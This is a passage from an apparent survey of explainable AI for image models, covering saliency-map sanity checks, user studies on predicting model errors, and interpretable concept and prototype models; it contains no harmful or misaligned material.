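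Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the parameters became random. In maps from methods that multiply by the pixels, the object's outline stayed visible, but the signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, became random. An analyst who looked only at the outlines could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine one.

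Grad-CAM's result was less clear on one measure, structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark in two images. Adebayo and colleagues found that, by this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for photographs stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The verdict that Grad-CAM passed is based on the other measures and on the visible changes in its maps.

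The finding on Guided Backpropagation also needed correction. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the method as completely invariant to random parameters, according to an erratum on the paper's code page, *sanity checks saliency*.

These results matter most for the sharp maps that Selvaraju and colleagues made by combining Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM locates the cat, and Guided Backpropagation adds details such as the stripes and ears. If those details barely depend on what the network learned, a user cannot conclude that the network used the stripes just because the map shows them.

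Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that maps for trained and random networks may look alike even when the method works, because most of the test pictures contain a single object in the middle. A good map for the trained network should highlight that object, and a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture.

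They built tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network would differ from a random network's map. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso, and only that photograph determined the label. After training, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one not trained on this task, it highlighted both halves. It therefore passed the redesigned test, as plain gradients did.

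This reply refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But with ordinary photographs of one object, a user still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, that a map must depend on the model it explains. They argue that this requirement may be too weak to show which method is better, and suggest comparing methods on tasks built so that the correct map is known. The blue-dot experiment is such a task, because the researchers knew which cue they had planted.

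Other researchers have kept using the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new, more interpretable transformer change greatly when its parameters are randomized. D-RISE also passed, since its maps became unintelligible with random parameters, but it could hardly have failed, because it relies entirely on the detector's outputs and a random detector produces random boxes.

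A more demanding check removes the heatmap's brightest pixels first and records how quickly the detector's output changes. If the heatmap is right, the detection should soon disappear. The reverse check starts from an empty picture and adds the brightest pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues used both checks to score three methods on YOLOv3. In the removal check, where lower is better, D-RISE scored 0.044, plain gradients 0.046 and Grad-CAM 0.076. In the reverse check, where higher is better, they scored 0.56, 0.46 and 0.41, in the same order. D-RISE came first in both but barely beat plain gradients in the removal check. Both checks also feed the detector half-erased pictures unlike any it was trained on, so some of the change in its output may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of evidence.

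## The dispute over whether explanations help people foresee errors

A program can detect signs of a fault in a heatmap, as the experiments with the red dot and the factory parts showed, but most users of a vision model have to look for them by eye. Researchers used to judge explanations mainly by asking people whether the explanations looked good or made the model seem trustworthy. In 2017 Parikh's group, which had argued since 2014 that vision systems fail without warning, set a harder test by asking people to predict which questions a vision model would get wrong. Neither heatmaps nor the model's confidence scores helped. Other groups have since reported both failures and successes, partly because they ran the test differently.

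### Testing whether people can predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two ways to test simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output. In a forward test, people study examples and then predict the output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with the model's output and predict the new output after the input is changed, for example by removing a sofa from under a dog.

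In a related task, failure prediction, people predict only whether the model's output will be right. If they can see what a picture shows, predicting failures is closely linked to predicting outputs. For example, someone who expects the model to label a photograph of a Pomeranian "cat" has foreseen an error. The model's output has to stay hidden in both tasks, because otherwise people could compare it with the picture instead of making a prediction.

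Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output can be meaningless if the explanation gives that output away. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays a predicted probability that nearly always reveals the output. People who see this display during the test will do well even if they have learned nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of examples and test people on another.

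The other flaw is a test on which people can score well by guessing the true label. If a classifier is right on 90% of the pictures, a person who names the animal in each one will predict 90% of its outputs but miss every error. Hase and Bansal prevent this by choosing test items so that the model is wrong on half of them, which lowers the score for naming the animal to 50%. In failure prediction, the equivalent strategy is to answer "it will be right" every time.

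Hase and Bansal also compare the same examples with and without explanations, and make people answer every item. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, using film reviews, and personal records from which a model predicted income. LIME improved people's predictions on the records by 11 percentage points, and explanations that showed a similar known case improved their counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These were the only significant gains in 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would appear significant by chance. The margins of error were around ten points, so smaller benefits could have gone unnoticed.

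The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that predictions were more accurate for explanations with higher ratings. Their data included no images, but the finding is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether they like a heatmap.

### Practice and explanations in visual question answering

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, studied a visual question answering (VQA) model that picked each answer from a list of 1,000. It answered 62.2% of the questions in a standard test correctly, compared with 83.3% for people. It tended to answer "2" when asked how many of something there were. When asked about the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it often named one of the main colours in the scene.

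In the first task, a baseline, 88 people with no practice judged 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions, predicting for each pair whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 59.88% of the time, less than the 61.52% they would have scored by answering "correct" every time.

People were too optimistic, since they expected a correct answer 75.46% of the time. They were especially hopeful about counting, which VQA models did badly. The published figures also show how many failures they foresaw. Let a be the share of the model's correct answers that people expected to be correct, and b the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be correct. Then

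0.6152 a + 0.3848 b = 0.7546

0.6152 a + 0.3848 (1 − b) = 0.5988

so a is about 0.79 and b about 0.70. People foresaw roughly 30% of the failures and wrongly doubted 21% of the correct answers. If successes and failures count equally, their accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for a constant guess, so they had some slight ability to tell the two apart.

In the main experiment, each person saw 100 pictures and worked with one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?" The first 50 pictures were for practice and the last 50 for the test. Some people got feedback after every practice picture. Others did a harder version, in which they had to predict the model's exact answer and many pictures were unrelated to the question.

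Some participants also saw one of three aids. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers. The second was a pair of attention maps, one for the picture and one for the words of the question. The third was a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's most confident answer. A later version of the paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), added groups that saw an aid only during practice or only during the test.

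| Condition | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every picture | 58.29% | 13.4% |
| Model's most common answer to that question | not applicable | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback on 50 pictures | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Feedback and any of the three aids | no significant difference from feedback alone | no significant difference from feedback alone |
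| Feedback and an aid during practice only | no significant difference from feedback alone | no significant difference from feedback alone |
| An aid during the test only, no feedback | no significant difference from no feedback | no significant difference from no feedback |

Practice raised people's accuracy by 13 points in predicting failures and by 30 points in predicting the model's exact answer, and they did not need to see its inner workings. They learned, for example, that the model answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" rather than a clock time, and that it estimated the number of people from the general layout of a scene.

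People may have improved at predicting failures partly because each person saw only one question, so feedback would soon have shown whether the model usually got it right. Someone who learned that the model usually miscounted people could score well by answering "wrong" every time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people predicting the model's exact answer did much better than they would have by always guessing its most common answer to the question. They give no such comparison for failure prediction, so it is unclear how much people learned about individual pictures.

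The failure of the confidence bars is weak evidence against confidence scores in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the VQA model's failures. A network that used only the five highest probabilities was right 61.43% of the time, hardly better than a constant guess, so the bars gave people little useful information. A network that used all 1,000 probabilities was right 81% of the time.

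The heatmaps did contain useful information. A network that used the question and Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 73.14% of the model's successes and failures, compared with 65% for one that used the question and general features of the picture. These networks learned from tens of thousands of examples, while people had only 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that may not have been there. One participant observed that the model could focus on the right part of the picture and still give a wrong answer.

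Hase and Bansal criticise the experiment because people saw explanations for the same items on which they were tested. That flaw would tend to make explanations look more useful than they are, so it cannot account for a negative result. A more serious concern is that only 14 people used each aid in each task in the 2017 version. With 50 test pictures per person, chance could produce a difference of four or five points between two groups of that size. The experiment rules out that heatmaps help as much as practice does, but they may still help slightly.

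Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried teaching people the model's habits by showing them groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which the model had given the same answer, and asking them to guess that answer. The groups made the patterns easier to see, and people guessed 68.7% correctly during practice, compared with 49.3% for those who practised on single pictures. But when tested on single pictures, those who had practised on groups scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the others.

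### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people and three classifiers, each of which chose between two classes. After excluding uncooperative participants, they had about 30 people in each group. Participants saw five pictures with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the outputs for seven new pictures, without heatmaps that could give away the answer. They did this three times.

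The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, but it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, each classifier was wrong on half the pictures shown, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal.

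The table shows the average share of outputs that people predicted correctly across the three tests. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those of the group without heatmaps. One group saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture without using the classifier.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
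| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradients times pixel values | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky result is good evidence that heatmaps can help people foresee errors. Anyone who predicted that the classifier would call a husky in the snow a wolf had foreseen an error, and the classifier was wrong on half the pictures. The comparison group had seen the same practice pictures and outputs, so Grad-CAM's 21-point advantage was in addition to any benefit from practice. But the researchers had built the fault into the classifier, and it followed a simple rule that people could find within 15 pictures when heatmaps highlighted the snow.

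The fox errors are closer to what most users face, because nobody planted them. No heatmap helped with these errors. Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, scored lowest of all, although the differences between the groups were not significant.

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failure. One was that the heatmaps for foxes did not reflect the network's computation well enough. They measured this with much the same removal check that Petsiuk and colleagues had used for detectors, and the fox heatmaps did no worse than the others. For the huskies and leaves, some of the methods that did best on the check were among the least useful to people, so a good score does not guarantee that a heatmap will help anyone.

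A second possibility was that the heatmaps were too complicated to read. The researchers estimated each map's complexity by how well a standard image format could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but complexity did not explain the result for the foxes.

They found a much stronger relationship with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap that highlights snow is easy to interpret. But if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the network may be responding to their shape, size or colour, and the heatmap can't show which, as with the Pomeranian's fur. Colin and colleagues conclude that people also need this information, and that better heatmaps alone may not supply it.

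This account fits the participant's remark about the VQA model, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only three pairs of classes that differ in many other ways. People who saw no heatmaps improved with practice on the leaves, from 70% in the first test to 79% in the third, but stayed at 59% on the foxes. The network's behaviour on foxes may be too irregular to learn from 15 pictures, with or without heatmaps.

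### Similar pictures as an explanation

One way to explain what a classifier responds to is to show people other pictures that it treats as similar. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a classifier that decided whether a picture was about baseball. The 149 participants predicted its output for three blocks of 20 pictures and got feedback after each one. In the first block, everyone saw each picture alone. In the second and third, one group continued this way, while the other also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the pictures whose features inside the classifier were most like its own.

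In the last block, people who saw neighbours correctly predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs on average, and the others 12.8, a highly significant difference. However, the classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so a person who always expected the correct label would have scored 14, which is higher than the group without neighbours and only slightly lower than the group with them.

The neighbours also revealed part of the answer, because people saw them during the test and they were selected using the same features the classifier used to decide. People gained most on pictures whose neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and did worse when few neighbours belonged to it. They may have learned to count baseball pictures among the neighbours without learning much about the classifier.

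That could still be useful to someone who wants a warning, but Glasgow and colleagues found an unexpected drawback when they also asked people what each picture really showed. The group that was shown neighbours gave the right answer 98.9% of the time before seeing them, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the two later measurements. The other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours named the correct class, compared with 99% of the others. If an explanation leads people to make the classifier's mistakes, they will also find those mistakes harder to notice.

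Practice alone helped little in the baseball experiment. The group without neighbours averaged 12.0 in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. The VQA model's habits were easy to spot because people saw the same question 100 times. The baseball classifier's errors were probably harder to learn because the researchers had deliberately chosen many pictures with neighbours from the other class.

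### Explanations fitted to the user

People who already understand part of a classifier's behaviour may need different examples from those who don't. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that chooses examples to fit each user.

1. Find a set of concepts, directions in the classifier's internal features that account for its decisions.
2. Ask the user to label some pictures, and estimate from the answers how much the user relies on each concept.
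3. For every training picture, use this estimate to predict how far an explanation would change the user's expectation of the classifier's output.
4. Show the pictures with the largest predicted change, each with its Grad-CAM heatmap and the classifier's output.

For a user who sorts objects by colour, the program would choose examples where shape decides the label. The idea comes from research suggesting that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about.

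Rong and colleagues compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that selects examples using the same user model for everyone. One hundred people each studied 20 explained examples selected by one of the methods, then predicted the classifier's output on 15 new pictures from four classes. People taught with I-CEE were 11.5% more accurate on road signs, a significant difference, but not significantly more accurate on birds. On the six bird pictures that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group correctly predicted its output 46.3% of the time and the other group 40.3%. With 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

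The road-sign result may have little to do with heatmaps. Bayesian Teaching had selected examples that were informative about only two of the four signs, so users had less chance to learn about the others. Some participants found the road-sign heatmaps unhelpful because the bright area always covered the whole sign. Also, no group saw the examples without heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help more than practice with examples alone.

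The experiment also didn't test examples chosen for each person. Rong and colleagues first taught everyone to distinguish only two of the classes, so that they would think like a simulated user defined in advance. They then gave everyone in the I-CEE group the examples chosen for that simulated user. The result supports teaching people about the classes they don't know, but it is still unknown whether the program can work out what a real person doesn't know.

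### Learning a model's weak spots

Explanations might help people learn what a model is generally bad at, even if they can't foresee a particular error. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), people ranked four types of question (actions, attributes such as colour, objects, and counting) by how well a visual question answering (VQA) model handled them. Each person saw 100 questions with the model's five most likely answers and their probabilities, and half of the groups also saw attention maps.

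Alipour and colleagues measured the correlation between the rankings and the model's real order of accuracy, with 1 being a perfect match. The maps raised the final correlation from 0.757 to 0.805 for an older model, and from 0.611 to 0.921 for a newer model they had built. They describe both improvements as significant, but the p-value for the older model was 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

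The result for the newer model is encouraging and does not contradict the findings of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. People saw the answers before they ranked the question types, so they were judging past performance rather than forecasting errors. Someone who has learned that a model counts badly will be careful with every counting question but won't know which counts are wrong. The experiment was also small, with ten people in each group and only four question types to rank.

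### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the explanations to a language model and ask it to predict the outputs of the model being explained. This is called automated simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model can score well without using the explanations.

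They tested the method on models that classify texts, for instance by the author's emotion or the profession of the person described. The tested model was wrong on half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given only the class names and a description of the task, with no examples or explanations, the language model scored above 0.7 on several collections. To reach 0.7, it had to predict at least 40% of the tested model's errors, because even a perfect score on the other texts contributes only 0.5.

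The most likely reason is that the two models make some of the same mistakes, so the language model can predict an error by making it too. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs stops people from succeeding by giving the true label, but it offers less protection when the test subject makes similar mistakes to the model under test. Vision networks also share many of their errors, so the same problem could arise if researchers used a vision-language model instead of people in a test with pictures.

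Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In one comparison, a description of dentists that used words such as "scholarship" and "professor" led to the same average score as one that used "dentistry" and "teeth". Three of the four language models improved a little with explanations, and the fourth got worse. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the models made no use of the explanations, and the benefit was clearest on the collection whose classes were hardest to tell apart.

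An earlier remedy replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the language model couldn't solve the task from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that reveal the hidden names. They created an explanation that only stated which class each label stood for. It contained no information about how the tested model worked, yet it beat all the genuine methods.

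These experiments used language models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. But researchers can't yet rely on a language model to determine whether an explanation helps people.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

To test whether explanations help people foresee errors on new pictures, researchers would ask people to predict whether a model will be right on each one, without showing them its output. One group would first practise with feedback alone, and another would practise on the same pictures with both feedback and explanations. A third group would get heatmaps unrelated to the model, as in the study by Colin and colleagues, in case having something extra to look at simply makes people pay more attention.

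None of the experiments with pictures described here meets all of these conditions with enough people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked the right question but tested only small groups. Colin and colleagues had suitable comparison groups and hid the heatmaps during the test. However, they asked people to predict which of two labels the model would give, and they used only one pair of classes to study errors they had not planted. Rong and colleagues had no group that practised without explanations.

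If people's scores typically vary by eight percentage points around their group's average, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of five points, and about 110 for a benefit of three points. They would also have to decide whether to give the groups equal numbers of pictures or equal time, because people who study a heatmap take longer over each picture and could have used that time to practise on more pictures.

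Studies should report both the share of failures that people foresee and the share of correct answers that they wrongly doubt, because a forecast can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. The untrained people in the 2017 baseline foresaw 30% of failures and doubted 21% of correct answers. At those rates, only about 3% of their doubts would be justified for a model that failed on 2% of questions. False alarms therefore become a bigger problem as models improve, as they do for automatic monitors.

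Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different kinds of fault. A heatmap can reveal that a classifier mistakes huskies for wolves because of the snow, but it may not reveal why another classifier confuses two kinds of fox. If explanations beat practice only when the fault is a shortcut like the snow, they would be most useful for checking a model before anyone relies on it, and would do little to help a user predict whether it will misclassify the next fox.

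## The dispute over whether opacity is the real obstacle

The heatmaps, attention maps and nearest neighbours in those experiments were added to networks that stayed opaque. Someone who blames opacity for unforeseen errors can therefore object that nobody tested the real solution, a model whose workings people can follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for building such models. Her opponents can point to older detectors that confused researchers despite their simple arithmetic, and to people who learned how a program tends to behave without seeing inside it.

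### Rudin's case against added explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use models that are interpretable by design. Developers restrict the form of such a model from the start, in a way that suits the field, so that a person can follow how it reaches each output.

She mainly criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so it has to be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

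A simple model that imitates an opaque one can match its outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a program that uses only age and criminal history can look as if it uses race.

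In her vision example, the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the one for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first would think it explained the label.

The argument about imitation applies only partly to heatmaps. A gradient map correctly calculates one property of the network, though it leaves out nearly everything else the network does, and Grad-CAM produces different maps for "cat" and "dog". A warning can also be useful without being faithful in every case, since failure predictors are often wrong and can still help.

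Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from using interpretable models, because they exposed faults in the data. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

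Rudin gives a general reason to expect such cases. The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one. Limited data often can't separate these models, so the set may be large, and a large set probably contains a model that people can understand. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee finding it. Her examples also come from tables with meaningful columns, such as age, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

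Rudin's demand covers only high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and counts image classification on the internet among the low-stakes uses. Medical scans are high-stakes, and Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but that an explained one would have too, so the example supports looking inside models more than it supports her preference for interpretable ones.

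### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) sets out one way to restrict a vision model, by requiring it to predict nameable features of the picture before it chooses a label.

1. Annotators mark every training picture for a list of concepts, such as "pointed ears" and "long muzzle".
2. A network learns to estimate the value of each concept from the picture.
3. A second model learns to compute the label from those values alone.
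4. In use, a person can read the estimated values, correct any that look wrong, and have the second model recompute the label.

Suppose the second model computes s = 2 × (pointed ears) − 3 × (long muzzle) and gives "cat" the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For the Pomeranian on the sofa, the network estimates 0.9 for pointed ears and 0.3 for a long muzzle, so s is 0.9 and the probability of "cat" is 0.71. If a user notices that the dog's muzzle is long and changes 0.3 to 1, s falls to −1.2, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.23, and the label becomes "dog".

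The user can see that the value for the muzzle is wrong before relying on the label. This warning is of little use here, since anyone who can judge the muzzle can recognise the dog, but it is more useful where the concepts are easier to judge than the label. On OAI, a collection of knee X-rays that a model grades for arthritis, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

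*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes training the two parts separately or jointly. In separate training, the second model learns from the annotators' values and receives the network's estimates only in use. In joint training, both parts learn from one penalty that adds their errors, which allows information to leak past the concepts. For example, the network might output 0.31 for "long muzzle" when it detects a sofa and 0.34 when it detects grass, and the second model could learn to tell these values apart. The user would read both as "probably not a long muzzle" and would not know that the sofa or grass had influenced the prediction.

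*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) changes the concept values to test whether a model's predicted label depends on them. If it does, correct values should improve the prediction and wrong ones should worsen it, while a model that bypasses its concepts will respond less. In the 2020 experiments, correcting the concepts did not substantially help a jointly trained model whose training heavily favoured the label over the concepts.

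The obvious way to limit hidden information is to allow only yes or no for each concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such strict models reach high accuracy once a user has corrected most of the concepts. But they start out far less accurate than the paper's own models, which limit leakage more gently, and they improve more slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts. A concept model whose reasons are easy to trust may therefore make more errors before a user corrects it.

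*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier chooses the label from the caption. For the 20 classes the model most often misclassified in each collection, adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points (from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers). This is evidence that the label depends on the caption. But the researchers took each phrase from the correct class, which gave away part of the answer, and a user who doesn't know the right class can't make the same correction.

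### Prototype models

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) proposed ProtoPNet, a model that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It needs only ordinary class labels, not a list of concepts.

1. A convolutional network converts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers.
2. The model stores prototypes, lists of the same length that represent typical parts of each class. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same class, so that a user can look at the part it stands for.
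3. For a new picture, the model measures the squared distance between each prototype and every cell. The smallest distance gives the prototype's similarity score.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each class, and applies softmax.

The score for class c is

score_c = w_c1 s_1 + w_c2 s_2 + … + w_cm s_m

where s_k is the similarity to prototype k and w_ck its weight for the class. Suppose the Pomeranian scores 3 for a cat's ear, 2.5 for a cat's fur and 2 for a dog's muzzle, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. "Cat" wins by 5.5 to 2. The user sees the dog's ear beside a cat's ear and can judge whether the comparison is a good one.

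Rudin, who worked on the design, stresses that this display is the actual computation and not a later reconstruction. That is true of the weighted sum, but the network that fills the grid is as opaque as before, and so is the network that estimates concepts in a bottleneck model. A user can check whether "long muzzle: 0.3" fits the picture, but if the network gets the muzzle wrong, the user can't see why or tell when it will happen again.

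*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the display can mislead. Each cell in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid depends on the entire image, but the display enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, so each cell seems to represent only a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. A bright spot on the ear therefore doesn't prove that the ear produced the match, just as the pasted elephant could change a detector's output for objects it didn't touch. The paper's method restricts how much of the picture can affect each cell.

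Other researchers have found the prototypes hard to use as reasons. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, observe that the prototypes tend to repeat the same few features. A matching ear could also mean a matching shape, colour or texture, the same ambiguity that made the fox heatmaps unhelpful. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore applies a separate explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes, although the model was meant to need no added explanation.

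Chen and colleagues claim that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined match some of the best deep models. Combining them also multiplies the number of prototypes a user has to examine. Rudin similarly describes ProtoPNet as "approximately as accurate" as the original networks. Both comparisons are with networks from the late 2010s, so they are weak evidence that an interpretable model could match a current vision-language model, which also handles far more kinds of pictures and questions.

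### Whether people can use the reasons

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether explanations let nearly 1,000 participants tell a model's right outputs from its wrong ones. It covered Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and BagNet, which classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches. The explanations made people trust outputs even when these were wrong, and the explanations for right and wrong outputs were too similar for people to tell which outputs were right.

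This counts against the hope that built-in reasons will be easier to judge than heatmaps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test was unfair to prototype models because it asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, sorted the prototypes by class, and hid the similarity values that the model uses to decide. With the Pomeranian, people would have seen the two ears but not the similarity value of 3 that decided the result. The objection is reasonable, but it does not affect the finding on Grad-CAM, and showing all the numbers might make the display harder to read.

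A cleaner test of transparency requires researchers to show or hide the workings of the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplied each feature by a number and added the results. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two features or eight, but its prices were identical for every group.

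In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. If a formula adds $300,000 per bathroom, for instance, it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $600,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, and few buyers would pay that much extra.

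People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the two bad ones. A model can thus be highly simulatable while its users miss its errors, because they can predict its output by doing the sum without realising that the sum makes no sense for this apartment.

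The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. So transparency did harm only under some conditions.

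The participants in the experiment were lay people working with numbers, and the model's mistakes all came from one odd feature that anyone could have noticed. A radiologist who reads concept values may do better. But the experiment refutes the general assumption that people who understand a model will catch its mistakes.

### Sea water that looked like a car

Opacity may not be the main cause, because the 2014 complaint about vision systems failing without warning covered fairly readable systems, such as the hand-designed vanishing-point estimator. In object detectors of the time, engineers designed the features, and a simple classifier learned how to weight them.

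One such detector reported a car, with a high score, in a patch of sea water. It used HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which record how strongly the edges in each small cell of a picture run in each direction. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) investigated the error by turning the features back into a picture.

1. From millions of image patches, learn two matching sets of building blocks, one of image fragments (U) and one of the HOG features that go with them (V).
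2. For the features φ of the puzzling patch, find a few weights α such that Vα is close to φ.
3. Combine the image fragments with the same weights. The picture is Uα.

The result looked like a car. Water and cars look plainly different in a photograph, but little of that difference remained after the conversion to edge directions. The same was true of the detector's top false alarms for people, chairs and cars, which included a bus mistaken for a chair and cherries mistaken for a person.

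To check that the features were at fault and not the classifier, Vondrick and colleagues had people classify image patches reconstructed from the features. Twenty-five workers judged each of about 5,000 patches per category. They did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. They were nearly perfect on the original photographs of chairs. Converting the photographs to features had evidently removed the information people needed to avoid the errors, so Vondrick and colleagues concluded that a better learning program or more data was unlikely to correct them.

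The reconstructions are themselves an added explanation, and because U contains fragments of natural images, the method may supply some car-like detail. The workers also tended to see people in abstract shapes. But they had the most trouble recognising reconstructions in roughly the same categories where detectors performed worst, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Someone who sees what the features preserve can therefore partly predict which objects the detector will do badly on.

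A defender of Rudin could argue that this case supports her view, because the detector was opaque due to its size. Every step of HOG was public, but Vondrick and colleagues say the features have too many dimensions for people to inspect, and the mystery was solved once people could see them. The vanishing-point estimator is harder to reconcile with her view, because nothing about it was hidden or too large to follow.

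### Errors that follow a rule

People can also learn when a program fails even if they can't see how it works. Gagan Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied this with a game. (This Bansal is not the first author of the specification sheets.) They call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong the model's error boundary.

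Players watched shapes pass on an assembly line while a program called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A player could accept Marvin's judgement, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no gain or loss. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so players could score only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

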